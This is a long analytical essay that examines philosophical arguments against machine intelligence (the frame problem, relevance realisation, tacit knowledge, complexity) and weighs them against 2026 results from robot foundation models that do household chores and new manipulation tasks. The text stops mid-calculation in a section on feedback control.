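Fixed weights don't confine a language model to familiar words. Its tokens are fragments that can spell new words, and if a user defines an invented word, the model can use it in its next answer. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) objects that such models remain limited to their training data and cannot keep learning during use, which it calls the "prediction frame problem". This is a weakness, since a model with fixed weights loses the new word after the conversation unless something stores it. But the limit is a practical one, because a program can also adjust its own weights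 while it runs.

Jaeger replies that any correlations a network finds were already "fully precoded in the data", even if no person could have detected them. This defends the premise but weakens it, because if every concept a network might form counts as part of its fixed frame, having a fixed frame no longer rules out any particular concept.

### Dividing the world into objects

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Brian Cantwell Smith argues that the world does not come divided into objects, and that dividing it up well is a large part of intelligence. The number of islands off a rocky coast, for example, depends on the tide and on how small a rock can be and still count as an island, so a sailor and a botanist may sensibly give different answers. Early AI researchers assumed a world of separate things with definite properties and left the program to reason about them.

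Fodor made a related point by jokingly defining a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. Switching on the fridge turns every particle in the universe into a fridgeon, so an action that seems to change very little changes a huge number of facts. The default rule that most things stay as they are works only with sensible categories, which logic does not supply. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) proposes the body as their source, arguing that which objects exist for an agent depends on how it can act.

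Smith calls the calculation that computers do "reckoning" and contrasts it with judgement, which involves caring whether one's description of the world is true and giving it up when it is not. He considered deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, a real advance because such a network can work from fine detail without anyone telling it what the objects are. But he argued that neither deep learning nor any other approach proposed by then would give a machine judgement. His argument leaves open whether other methods might succeed.

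Part of what he means by judgement would show in behaviour. Suppose a robot has learned to treat ridges in a duvet as wrinkles, but one ridge is a sleeping cat. If it keeps calculating how best to remove a wrinkle, it will pull harder. It should notice that the ridge is the wrong shape and moves by itself, and stop treating it as a wrinkle. Engineers can train and test for this, for instance by putting unfamiliar things under the duvet, but they cannot test in the same way whether the robot cares about the truth.

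### Learning relevance from examples

Dreyfus's regress threatens any system that has to pick out the relevant features before it can start on a problem. In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) argue that every search has this difficulty, because a program must know which features matter to limit the search, and finding those features takes another search. They say rules of thumb don't help, because choosing the right one already takes a sense of what is relevant.

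The statistical reply is that a trained network never makes this separate choice. It puts all its input through the same arithmetic, and training adjusts the weights until the useful features have the most effect. Many current networks do this partly through an operation called attention. For each item in the input, the network computes a score sᵢ for every item it might draw on, then turns the scores into shares:

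share of item i = e^(sᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ)

If the robot with the teacup is making tea, the teapot might get an invented score of 3, the spoon 1 and the bare shelf 0, which gives them shares of about 84%, 11% and 4%. If it is cleaning the cupboard, the same weights can give the shelf the highest score, because the scores depend on the rest of the input, including the instruction. This means nobody has to list the contexts. A real network has many such steps, and their shares don't neatly match what a person would call relevant, but the steps show how relevance can vary with context without a regress.

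This method examines everything in the input. Comparing 10,000 items with one another takes 100 million scores, which a modern chip can manage, though Dennett's robots could not have carried out as many logical proofs. The method cannot weigh what is missing from the input, such as a spoon hidden inside the cup. The robot has to look inside the cup or rely on what it has learned about cups.

Language models can miss even an obvious fact if nobody mentions it. For example, a user wants to get a car washed at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) treats this as a modern case of the frame problem, since the question omits the car's location, and cites an evaluation by Ryan Allen in which most leading models failed on the first attempt. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) includes answers from Gemini and DeepSeek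 that recommend walking because the distance is short, overlooking that the car has to get there too.

Changing the prompt can fix the mistake. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested a method that makes the model state its goal first. In a ten-line prompt, the method produced the right answer every time, but in a 60-line prompt of the kind used in a commercial product, it succeeded in only 0–30% of attempts. A better prompt could not remove a limit in principle, so this failure is a practical one. It is still serious, because a household robot will usually have far more to distract it than 60 lines of text.

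The evidence on improvised tools is also mixed. *Reasoning about Affordances* (2025) quotes contradictory answers from GPT-3.5 about whether a saucepan is the right shape to hammer in a nail. The later GPT-4o correctly identifies the pan's flat, heavy base as suitable for the job and a screwdriver as poorly suited.

Qian and colleagues set a harder test, with about 14,000 tasks in which a model had to choose an object and the part of it to use, such as the tip of a key to open a sealed box. On average, the ten models chose the right object in 51% of tasks, but both the right object and the right part in only 19%. They did better when the improvised use was common. Larger models helped only up to a point. In the Qwen3 family, the score for object and part rose from 19% with 4 billion parameters to 25% with 14 billion, but only to 26% with 32 billion.

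This pattern is weak evidence for the large-world argument, though its supporters might well expect it. GPT-5.2 generated the tasks, and a language model selected the best solution, so a sensible alternative could count as wrong. The tested models were also older than the best of late 2026, and in the main test they worked from written descriptions and could not try anything out.

The defenders' main answer, which does not depend on scores, is that a network's standard of relevance comes from its designers. Roli and colleagues point out that designers choose the training data and the measure of success. Without a goal set from outside, they argue, accidental regularities in the data would count as much as any others. This is a good description of how engineers train networks today. But a standard that comes from people may still be correct, and a robot that has learned what people consider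 worth saving may save the right things.

### Whether people escape the restriction

People also overlook what matters. The AI researcher Drew McDermott pointed out that they often fail to foresee the results of an action even when they have all the information they need, as beginners at chess do. Fodor answered that human error does not explain how people decide what to consider and what to ignore. He was right that this needs explaining, but our not knowing how people do it is no evidence that machines can't do something similar.

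People don't usually invent new uses for things, either. *Lifeworld Analysis* assumes that people use objects in customary ways, but allows that they improvise when they get stuck, for example by prying open a lid with a spoon handle. A machine could therefore do a good deal of housework using objects only in customary ways, and would need to improvise only occasionally.

Jaeger claims that even a bacterium can deal with the problem of relevance, because it has evolved mechanisms that distinguish nutrients from toxins. But a bacterium responds only to what its receptors detect, and those receptors came from natural selection much as a robot's sensors come from engineers. If this is enough to solve the problem, then a system with fixed categories can solve it. Jaeger would reply that the bacterium builds its own receptors and dies if it gets things wrong. That may be an important difference,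 but it concerns what the bacterium is and what it needs, and doesn't show that its categories are any less fixed than a robot's.

Roli and colleagues conclude that no algorithm could reproduce everything an organism does. They argue that organisms can find new affordances and algorithms cannot, so the conclusion is only as strong as their case about algorithms. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, makes a similar complaint about a separate argument by Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, which is based on the complexity of the brain. He says their argument shows only that the task is practically impossible with current mathematics.

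### Whether anything has to matter to the machine

A living thing has to work constantly to stay alive, so food and poison matter to it. Jaeger contrasts this with an algorithm, which people can store, erase and reload without affecting its performance, and which "cannot want or need anything, because it is not alive". Even if he is right, a device can respond to what matters to people without wanting anything itself, as a smoke alarm does when it warns them of a fire. A household robot would have to track a far wider range of human concerns, but it wouldn't have to share them.

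The premise about needs is therefore more convincing as a claim about meaning than as one about performance. Perhaps nothing is ever relevant to the robot itself. That doesn't show that it would make beds badly, because a system can respond well to what matters even if it doesn't matter to the system, as the smoke alarm does. Having needs might still help a robot decide what to do when nobody has given it a goal. But the robot with the coconut already has a goal, and Roli and colleagues still say it must fail, so its lack of needs cannot be the whole explanation.

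Roli and colleagues also consider the objection that observers may be unable to distinguish a sophisticated algorithm from a true agent. They call it "quite serious" and accept that, if it is right, their argument may have no practical importance. Jaeger and colleagues likewise allow that algorithms can superficially mimic the way living things find what is relevant. Roli and colleagues answer that their account of agency explains more about organisms, including how they maintain and repair themselves. That may give biologists a reason to adopt the account, but it doesn't give anyone grounds to expect a robot to fail at housework.

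### What would count against the argument

Experiments can test the large-world argument as a claim about performance. *Developing Intelligent Robots that Grasp Affordance* proposes a robot that would learn to recognise and exploit affordances by associating its own actions with what it senses. If the argument is right, no such robot could find a truly new use.

A fair test would give the robot a goal and some newly made objects, because people have already described many odd uses for familiar ones such as a screwdriver. The solution should take several steps, with no visible progress until the last, as with the coconut. The experimenters would need access to the training data to check that it contained no solution to the same problem. They would also need to compare the robot's success rate with that of random attempts and of people given the same objects. If the robot repeatedly did much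 better than chance, the claim that algorithms cannot find new affordances would be false. If its success rate stayed near chance even with more data and more varied experience, while people succeeded, the claim would become more plausible, though still unproven.

Defenders could still say that the use was implicit in what the robot had learned. That would be more than an excuse only if they said before the test which uses they consider implicit. If they count everything a trained network does as implicit in its training, no behaviour could count against them. Nor could any behaviour count against the claim that nothing matters to a machine, even if the robot opened the coconut and moved the jigsaw safely to a table before making the bed.

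## Robots that learn: results in unfamiliar homes and on new tasks

A robot foundation model is one large network trained on recordings of many robots, tasks or people and then adapted to particular jobs. In 2026 three companies tested such models in situations missing from the training data. Figure sent a humanoid robot into homes it had never entered. Generalist AI gave its robots a single short demonstration of each new task. Physical Intelligence had a pair of robot arms fold shirts, although nobody had recorded those arms folding laundry. The results bear on the arguments from tacit knowledge and from open-ended situations, but all three companies designed, ran and scored their own tests.

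### From camera images to motor commands

Physical Intelligence's model π0.7 is a network with about five billion adjustable numbers (Ai, Amin and colleagues, *π0.7*, 2026). Roughly four billion come from Gemma 3, a Google model already trained on images and text. Another 860 million form an "action expert", which produces the movements.

The network receives images from up to four cameras, including one on each wrist, along with up to six earlier frames from each camera, taken one second apart. It also receives the positions of the robot's joints and a written instruction such as "peel vegetables". From these it calculates the next 50 motor commands together, which is one second of movement for most of the company's robots. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 commands before switching to a new set based on newer images, so it can adjust its movements within a second if a potato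 rolls away.

Training is mostly imitation. It adjusts the network's parameters (θ) to make the recorded commands (a) more probable, given the sensor readings (o) and the context (C), which includes the instruction. It does this by maximising the average of log π_θ(a | o, C).

The simplest kind of imitation can fail when people do the same job in different ways. Suppose a robot has to move a cup past a vase, and the arm swings 30° to the left in half the recordings and 30° to the right in the other half. A network that minimises squared error will choose the angle x that makes ½(x − 30)² + ½(x + 30)² as small as possible. This expression equals x² + 900, so the minimum is at x = 0, and the arm goes straight ahead into the vase.

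The action expert avoids this by using flow matching. In the method's basic form, the training program takes a recorded command a and a random number ε and mixes them in proportion τ to get (1 − τ)ε + τa. The network learns to predict a − ε, the direction from the random number to the command. If the recorded angle is 30° and the random number is −10°, an even mix is 10° and the correct prediction is +40°. When the robot is working, the action expert starts with random numbers and moves them in the directions it predicts, in five steps. In the vase example, a number that starts on the right will usually end up near 30° and one that starts on the left near −30°, and hardly any will stay in the middle.

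Recordings also differ in quality. Physical Intelligence included clumsy demonstrations and failed attempts in the training data, and people marked the mistakes and scored each recording's quality from 1 to 5. The network receives these labels and the recording's length as part of its input. When the robot is in use, the engineers always set the labels to quality 5 and no mistakes. Ai and colleagues tested the labels on the task of folding T-shirts and shorts. Networks trained with the labels kept improving as the researchers added worse recordings, while networks trained without the labels could get worse.

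A person or a second network breaks a long job, such as "clean the kitchen", into steps like "open the fridge door". A third network can generate pictures of how the scene should look after each step. The pictures show details the words leave out, such as how the gripper should hold the handle.

Some robot models also improve by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. The robot attempts a task many times, and training makes the movements that led to better results more likely. Physical Intelligence had already used this method to train separate versions of an earlier model to make espresso, fold laundry and build cardboard boxes. The company included recordings of those versions doing these tasks in π0.7's training data. Ai and colleagues report that π0.7, a single model, was about as successful as each specialised version at its own task, and that it finished more laundry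 and more boxes per hour.

### Thirty unfamiliar homes

Figure tested whether a robot that had learned a chore in some places could do it in others. Adcock (2026), the company's chief executive, announced that Figure had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and posted four hours of video of the robot working in them. "Zero-shot" in the title of Figure's own write-up, *Zero-Shot 30-Home Generalization*, means that the model, Helix 2.5, had no training data from these homes or for the particular toys, towels and bedding.

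Figure made three versions of its pretrained network, one for each chore, and used them unchanged in every home. Infobae reports that an AI model, and then a person, checked beforehand that none of the test objects appeared in the training data for the chores. Staff scattered the toys over floors, sofas and tables, put down the towels without controlling how they creased, and messed up the beds. An attempt counted as a failure if the robot folded a towel but didn't get it into the basket, or if a person had to step in for safety.

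PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, reproduces the results from Figure's chart:

| Chore | Pretrained on human behaviour | Not pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Putting 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| Folding four towels and putting them in a basket | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Making a bed | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
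| All three | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

Figure's text gives the last figure as 9%, although 35 out of 420 is 8.3%.

The robot did worst at tidying toys, but it may have handled each toy more reliably than each towel. It had to put away about 14 toys without a single failure. If each toy had the same independent chance p of reaching the basket, the chance of success with all 14 would be p¹⁴, so a 40% success rate implies that p is about 94%. By the same calculation, a 62% success rate with four towels implies only about 89% per towel.

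The same calculation for the robot without pretraining gives 81% per toy and 54% per towel. These are rough estimates because failures are not really independent and one safety stop ends the whole attempt. Still, even the robot without pretraining could probably put away most individual toys. The improvement from 81% to 94% per toy is useful but modest, and it becomes an eightfold difference when the whole task is scored. Whole-task scoring is still the better measure for someone who wants the floor completely cleared.

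Figure's previous model, Helix 02, learned from recordings made in the same places where the company tested it. Helix 2.5 matched Helix 02's success rate with half as much data on the chores, according to the Chinese news report *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (凤凰网, 2026). If the comparison was fair, the robot no longer needs recordings from the home it will work in, which removes one of the main practical obstacles to using it there.

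The same report describes a video in which the robot fails to grasp the last thing on the floor, moves to a different angle and tries again. Smith thought people depend on this kind of feedback when their model of a situation turns out to be wrong. The robot is slow, however, and took more than five minutes to fold four towels.

The robot attempted each chore only four or five times per home. Attempts in the same home share a bed, a floor and lighting, so they provide less information than the same number of attempts in different homes would. Figure also chose the homes and the chores. The results are therefore good evidence that the robot's skills transfer to new places, but poor evidence of how often it would succeed in a home that someone else picked.

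### An arm that had never folded a shirt

Physical Intelligence changed the robot but kept the task the same. Its recordings of folding came mostly from small, light two-armed robots. Ai and colleagues then used π0.7 to fold shirts with a pair of UR5e arms, which are longer, much heavier industrial arms that stand at the sides of the table. The training data included UR5e arms doing other jobs and other arms folding laundry, but no UR5e arms folding laundry.

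π0.7 succeeded in 80% of its attempts. For comparison, ten of the company's most experienced operators controlled the same arms remotely. They had spent an average of 375 hours operating the company's robots but had never folded a shirt with these arms, and they had three attempts each without practice. Ai and colleagues put their success rate at 80.6%, although no whole number of successes in 30 attempts gives exactly that figure. With so few attempts, the operators' true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 90%, so the match is looser than it looks. These people were also working through an awkward machine, and they could presumably have folded the shirt by hand almost every time.

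The way the robot gripped the cloth is better evidence of what it had learned than its success rate is. Operators of the small robot often tilted the gripper and pressed the cloth against the table before lifting it. With the UR5e arms, π0.7 gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits those arms better. To bag a shirt, operators had held the bag open with one of the small robot's arms and put the shirt in with the other. π0.7 used only one UR5e arm, which was tall enough to reach in from above.

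A program that only replayed recorded movements could not have done either of these things. But the recordings of UR5e arms doing other jobs may well include grips from above, so the network could have combined the grip from one set of recordings with the folding order from another. Ai and colleagues report that the model often succeeds in more than 90% of attempts at tasks it was trained on, and in 60–80% when the task, or the combination of task and robot, is new.

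### Learning a task from one demonstration

The robots in Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, published in August 2026, had even less information to work from. The GEN-1.5 network's memory holds the last 30 seconds of video, sensor readings and commands. An engineer records a demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, for instance with a pair of hand-held grippers, and inserts it into this memory. The robot immediately attempts the task. The network's weights don't change, so the demonstration affects the robot only as part of its input, much as a language model can use an invented word that a user has just defined.

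Generalist AI tried this with ten short tasks, including opening a zip, twisting the lid off a jar and taking money out of a wallet. On average, the robot succeeded in 59% of its attempts. Ten training steps on five minutes of recordings, or about 50 demonstrations per task, raised the average to 83%. A single step on one minute of recordings gave 66.5% on a new task. Previous robot models could need tens of thousands of steps to learn a task. The ten steps changed the weights by less than 0.15%, which Generalist AI takes as a sign that the network already contained most of what it needed.

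The contribution of the single demonstration is less clear. Generalist AI doesn't report the number of attempts, or the success rate for the same tasks without a demonstration or with a demonstration of some other task. A robot in front of a closed jar might twist the lid even without a demonstration. The company does describe cases in which the demonstration seems to matter. When engineers inserted separate recordings of unzipping a pouch and taking money out of it, the robot did both in turn, with movements in between that neither recording contained. A real robot also carried out tasks from demonstrations recorded in a simulator, although the model had never been trained on simulated data. Generalist AI says that skills acquired this way are more brittle than those acquired by training.

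### A banana, a dustpan and an air fryer

If the training data contained something very similar to a supposedly new task, the robot may have done little more than repeat it. The dispute over this matters for the large-world argument that an algorithm cannot discover new uses for things.

In Generalist AI's best example, engineers trained GEN-1.5 on five minutes of recordings of a person sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush. They then replaced the robot's brush with other objects. It swept the block into the bowl with a banana much as before. When given a dustpan, it lifted the block and tipped it into the bowl, an action nobody had shown it.

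Neither use is completely new. Sweeping is an unusual use of a banana, but the robot had just learned the movement with a brush. Lifting and tipping was a new way to do this task, but people normally use a dustpan in a similar way. A stronger example would combine an unusual use of an object with a movement that the robot had not learned for the task.

Generalist AI used a language-based search to look for similar activities in 1,891,392 scenes from its pretraining data. The closest matches had little in common with the task, and the company says that, as far as it knows, the data contain no dustpan used in this way. But such a search could easily miss a relevant recording. For example, the description of a long kitchen-cleaning recording might not mention that somebody scooped up crumbs with a dustpan and tipped them into a bin. A search by movement would be more convincing. The company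 also gives no figures for how often such improvisations succeed.

The robot also improvised around obstacles. After one training step on putting a block into a bowl, it sometimes removed a sheet of paper that covered the bowl, and sometimes put the paper back afterwards. When a Lego brick stuck to the fingers of one hand, the robot pulled it off with the other. Improvisation became more common when the engineers trained the model less on the particular task, so it probably comes from pretraining.

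Pretraining can also produce behaviour that nobody asked for. Models trained only to put one block into one bowl sometimes sorted all the blocks by colour. Generalist AI regards this as a kind of physical common sense. But in the bedroom with the half-finished jigsaw, a tendency to organise might lead the robot to put the pieces back in their box.

Physical Intelligence's main example was loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. π0.7 could not do this when given only a general instruction for the whole job, but it could when a person gave it one instruction at a time, such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". Ai and colleagues then used the person's instructions to train another network to take over that role. With the network giving the instructions, the robot did about as well as it had with the person, and nobody had to record any new movements.

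The company had not deliberately collected any recordings of this task, but its training data included similar ones. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, the team found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, and others in DROID, a public robot dataset. In one DROID video, a different type of arm opens the drawer of an air fryer and places a bottle inside. The task would be almost the same with a sweet potato instead of the bottle. Physical Intelligence considers the recordings "quite different" from what its own robot did.

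Ai and colleagues accept that, with so much data, it is hard to tell which tasks are truly new. They argue that this matters little in practice, because recombining familiar parts is the essence of this kind of generalisation. They are right for somebody who just wants a sweet potato cooked, but the difference matters to people who have to predict where the robot will fail. A robot that needs a close match in its data will fail with an appliance that opens in a way nobody has recorded, whereas one that has learned something general about handles and drawers should manage many such appliances.

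### Telling new behaviour from recall

Setting a task in which the familiar behaviour is wrong can help distinguish recall from generalisation. In Physical Intelligence's recordings of clearing a table, rubbish goes into the bin and dishes go into a tub. Ai and colleagues instructed π0.7 to put the rubbish in the tub and the dishes in the bin. Earlier models struggled with this reversed task, while π0.7 did much better. It could also move food from a microwave to a fridge, although the company had only collected recordings of the reverse. For this it depended on the generated pictures of the goal.

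This rules out the simplest form of recall, in which seeing a table triggers a stored routine. It doesn't show that the robot can invent a movement, because the robot already had plenty of practice at picking things up and putting them down.

Physical Intelligence could test recall more directly by deleting every recording that includes an air fryer and retraining π0.7. If the robot could still load an air fryer with coaching, those recordings would not explain its success. Retraining a model this large is expensive, but the company has done a broader experiment of this type. It trained one version of π0.7 without the most varied fifth of its robot data and another without a random fifth. The first version did much worse on short new tasks, even though both had the same amount of data.

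This shows that varied experience helps with new tasks, but not why. Varied recordings might teach the network something general. They are also the most likely to include something that closely resembles the test tasks, so we would expect the same result if the network were relying on recall.

Newly made objects would separate the two explanations better. After training ends, engineers could design a series of boxes, starting with ordinary drawers and ending with catches that no manufacturer has used. Success should collapse as soon as the mechanism no longer matches a recording if the robot relies on recall, but decline more gradually if it has a general grasp of how things open. Generalist AI's dustpan test included no comparison with people or with random attempts, and the solution took only a few seconds, so the test falls well short of the coconut problem that Roli and colleagues described.

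### Tests run by outsiders

The best-known independent results are for older models, and they are lower than the companies' figures. Stanford researchers organised the 2025 BEHAVIOR challenge, in which teams used a simulated robot to attempt 50 household chores. The winning team adapted π0.5, a predecessor of π0.7, and scored 26%. The scoring gave partial credit for unfinished chores, so the robot completed at most 26% of the chores.

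RoboChallenge, which the Chinese robotics company Dexmal and the AI platform Hugging Face launched the same year, tests models on 30 tabletop tasks with real robot arms. After training on demonstrations of each task, π0.5 succeeded in about 43% of its attempts. RoboChallenge is independent of Physical Intelligence but not of the industry, since Dexmal develops its own robot models.

These results aren't directly comparable with Figure's 56%. The BEHAVIOR chores took place in simulation, and many had more stages than folding four towels. The RoboChallenge robots stood at a table rather than walking around a stranger's bedroom, but the organisers chose tasks to expose weaknesses. The gap could come from older models, harder tasks, or the advantage companies gain by choosing their own tests. Only a test of the 2026 models on tasks chosen by others would show how much each contributes. For Helix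 2.5, Figure would probably have to lend out its robot as well as its software, because the model controls the company's own humanoid.

RoboArena, a network of university laboratories, has a good method for comparing robot policies. Evaluators choose their own tasks, so a company cannot pick ones that suit its model. They run two policies one after the other on the same type of arm, without knowing which is which. Some of the organisers also work at Physical Intelligence, but the blind comparisons limit how much this could affect the scores. The method is better at ranking policies than at measuring how reliable they are, because a policy can win a comparison without finishing the task.

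### Skills that nobody put into words

The company results count strongly against the argument from tacit knowledge, at least for manual skills. Nobody wrote rules for how to straighten a duvet or where to grip a shirt, yet the robots succeeded at both in most attempts. The results would still count against the argument if an independent test halved the success rates. Helix 2.5 is an especially clear case because, as Infobae reports, Figure pretrained it from random weights on human behaviour alone. Its predecessor started from a model already trained on text and images.

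The engineers agree with Polanyi that people cannot fully describe such skills, and they design their systems accordingly. Generalist AI uses demonstrations partly because showing somebody how to press two Lego bricks together is far easier than explaining it. Ai and colleagues give π0.7 pictures of the goal partly because the look of a neatly folded T-shirt is hard to describe. They also use quality scores that draw on tacit knowledge, since a person can rate one attempt 5 and another 2 without being able to explain the difference.

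The air fryer result is the opposite of what the argument implies. π0.7 could already open the drawer and handle the sweet potato, the parts of the job that people find hard to describe. It lacked the order of the steps, which is easy to write down. Written instructions were enough because the robot already had the manual skills, whereas the beginners in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial had to acquire theirs.

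None of these tests involved much of what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge. Figure counted a towel as properly folded if its four corners came within an inch of each other. A household might fold its towels in thirds to fit a narrow shelf, and expect a guest to notice this from the towels already there. A robot could perhaps learn this from enough recordings of cupboards, but Figure did not test it.

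### Variety within a familiar kind of task

The results provide less evidence about open-ended situations. The 30 homes differed in many ways, including bed height, table friction and the space around the furniture. Figure did not give the robot a list of these differences, but the robot still finished more than half of its attempts. A robot therefore does not need a complete list of possibilities to do useful work in an unfamiliar room.

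But Figure had decided in advance what mattered. In the tidying test, all the toys had to go into the basket, and the published criteria did not require the robot to leave anything where it was, so a robot that put every small object into the basket could have passed. The test covered many variations of one familiar kind of task, whereas the frame problem also concerns kinds of things nobody has thought of.

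Physical Intelligence came a little closer to testing whether a robot can judge what is relevant. Ai and colleagues put π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data and gave it sequences of three to six instructions. The rooms were messy, so the robot had to work out which of many objects each instruction concerned. A separate test used deliberately indirect instructions, such as a request for the object that the speaker would use to eat soup. π0.7 did much better than the company's earlier models. Still, the robot was interpreting a standard of relevance that people had supplied, since somebody who asks for a thing to eat soup with has already indicated that the spoon matters and the plate doesn't.

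Roli and colleagues' premise that an algorithm's goals come from outside is therefore true of all three systems. Their conclusion that algorithms cannot find new uses for objects now looks weaker, because a robot with a banana did better than chance. They could still reply that the use was implicit in the nearly two million recorded scenes, and Generalist AI's search is not thorough enough to refute this.

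A small change to Figure's test would make it a test of relevance. The staff could leave one object among the toys that should stay where it is, such as a half-built model on the coffee table or a hearing aid on the arm of the sofa. The instructions would not mention it, and an attempt would fail if the robot put it in the basket. The staff would have to use a different object in every home and keep the choices from the engineers, who could otherwise train the robot to leave those objects alone.

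## Systems too complex to predict

A robot that leaves the hearing aid on the sofa still has to work in a home that keeps changing. The duvet settles differently after every pull, and the people who live there change their habits. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Landgrebe and Smith argue that mathematics cannot describe such systems well enough for a computer ever to match human intelligence. Jobst Landgrebe founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo (not the Brian Cantwell Smith who wrote about missile warnings). The second edition (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025) keeps the core argument and adds a chapter on the limits of physics and a discussion of large language models.

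### The argument from complexity

Landgrebe and Smith define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence, or that deals with the problems of the human world about as well as people do. Their case against it, slightly simplified, has four premises:

- The only way to build an AGI is to write software that emulates the human brain and nervous system.
- Software can emulate a system only if somebody has a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour.
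- Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
- The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.

If all four are true, AGI is impossible, and Landgrebe and Smith mean this strictly. They put AGI in the same class as a program that can tell, for every other program, whether it will ever stop, which mathematicians have proved cannot exist. They contrast this with controlled nuclear fusion that yields more energy than it uses, which they consider impossible only with present technology. They also say no machine will match the general intelligence of a crow. *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2021) rules out even that of a bee.

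The 2021 paper contrasts complex systems with "logic systems", such as a car or the solar system, whose behaviour people can calculate almost exactly. A fixed list of quantities can describe a logic system, while a complex system can acquire new quantities, as when a child learns to swim. The parts of a complex system also interact differently in different surroundings. Complex systems are non-ergodic, which roughly means that an average is a poor guide to how a particular case will develop.

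A bet illustrates the last property. A player stakes all her money on each toss of a coin, gaining 50% on heads and losing 40% on tails. Averaged over all possible players, wealth grows by 5% per toss, so £100 becomes about £265 after 20 tosses. But a head and a tail together leave a player with 1.5 × 0.6 = 90% of what she had, so a typical player, who gets ten of each, ends up with about £35.

This bet is non-ergodic, yet a two-line program models it exactly. A very short formula can also produce chaos, another of the seven marks of complexity that the philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023) lists in his review of the book. These properties make individual outcomes hard to predict, but they don't prevent us from modelling a system mathematically. A system whose rules change in ways that nobody has described is harder to model, and Landgrebe and Smith's claim about training data depends on this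 kind of change.

### Learning from a system that keeps changing

A network learns from a sample, so it is reliable only if the sample resembles the data it later receives. According to USI's *The mathematical limitations of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), a report on a seminar in Lugano, Barry Smith said that the training data must vary about as much as the data the system will work on, and that nobody can assemble such a sample for language or the human mind. The 2021 paper goes further and says that a non-ergodic process has no stable distribution to sample from, so no amount of data is representative. A model trained on recorded conversations is therefore bound to fail before long, even if it handles the next one.

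This is right as a claim about guarantees. But people also learn to converse from a limited number of past conversations, so the argument needs a further reason why people can cope with the changes and a machine can't.

How fast the rules change also matters. If the right answer to some question drifts by 1% a month, a model retrained once a year will be up to 12% out, while one retrained every month will be only about 1% out. Retraining handles gradual drift but not a sudden change, such as a new law that takes effect overnight, unless someone gives the model that information.

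In 2021 Landgrebe and Smith thought that no machine would be able to respond spontaneously over a longer conversation as people do, and noted that chatbots still could not smoothly book a flight. Language models now hold long, unscripted conversations. Landgrebe and Smith reply that these models only compute likely continuations and understand nothing. Even if that is so, the sampling argument predicted that machines would perform poorly, and the objection that they perform well without understanding is a separate one.

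### Equivalent function instead of a copy of the brain

Rapaport objects that the book shows only what current mathematics cannot do. He also rejects the premise that an AGI must emulate the brain, and quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." Rapaport distinguishes emulation from simulation. Two programs that sort a list by different methods simulate each other because they produce the same result, but they don't emulate each other because their procedures differ. In his view, an AGI needs only to produce results within the range that people achieve.

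Rapaport adds that an imperfect model may be good enough. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have the sort of reliability a mathematical proof provides, but human drivers don't have it either. Rapaport would instead compare the total number of serious accidents that self-driving cars and human drivers have.

Landgrebe and Smith answer that their argument does not depend on perfection. They say that people cannot model even how a parrot finds food in a new situation, and so have no idea how to emulate it, even approximately. They attribute this to human mathematical ability, which they think can capture only regularities, probably for biological reasons.

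This answer weakens the book's claim. The proof about programs that never stop covers every possible program, whoever writes it. A limit on human mathematicians would not obviously apply to a network whose weights are set by training, and nobody had to write equations for folding a shirt before a robot could fold one. Rapaport also points out that the book doesn't contain the kind of proof it claims to. Instead, Landgrebe and Smith rely partly on the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who concluded that nobody would ever find a way to model complex systems mathematically.

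Simon adds that forecasters may be unable to predict the minute a particular hurricane will reach land, but they can build a model that behaves as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, a machine could have human-level intelligence without matching any particular person's brain. Landgrebe and Smith reply that a program can mimic some of a complex system's output without being a complex system itself. That is true, but the output is enough for a practical task such as making a bed.

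Simon also questions whether people cope with complex systems as well as the argument requires. People's best tools for dealing with hurricanes are imperfect computer models. If relying on these models counts as coping, machines can cope that way too, and if it doesn't, people can't cope either. Landgrebe and Smith respond that this "coping argument" is Simon's and not their book's, and agree that it is flawed. However, in their 2021 paper they do argue from the premise that an artificial agent must cope with surroundings full of complex systems.

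### Prediction and control

Landgrebe and Smith describe turbulence, the irregular swirling of a fluid, as one of the simplest complex systems, and say that nobody can model it well enough to compute the flow. Rapaport asks what turbulence has to do with thinking, and they answer that the blood vessels supplying the brain are full of it. But people have long controlled machines that contain turbulent fluids. In the late eighteenth century, James Watt fitted steam engines with a governor, a pair of spinning weights that partly closed the steam valve when the engine ran too fast and opened it when the engine slowed. Watt didn't have to predict how the steam would swirl, because the governor responded to the effect on the engine's speed.

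For example, suppose a quantity x should stay at zero, but any deviation doubles at every step. If x starts at 0.001, it reaches 0.001 × 2¹⁰ = 1.024 after ten steps. Someone who measures x only once, to within 0.001, therefore can't predict whether it will be near −1, 0 or 1 ten steps later.

Now let a machine measure x at every step, with the same accuracy, and push back by twice the measured value. If e is the error in the measurement, then

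next x = 2x − 2(x + e) = −2e

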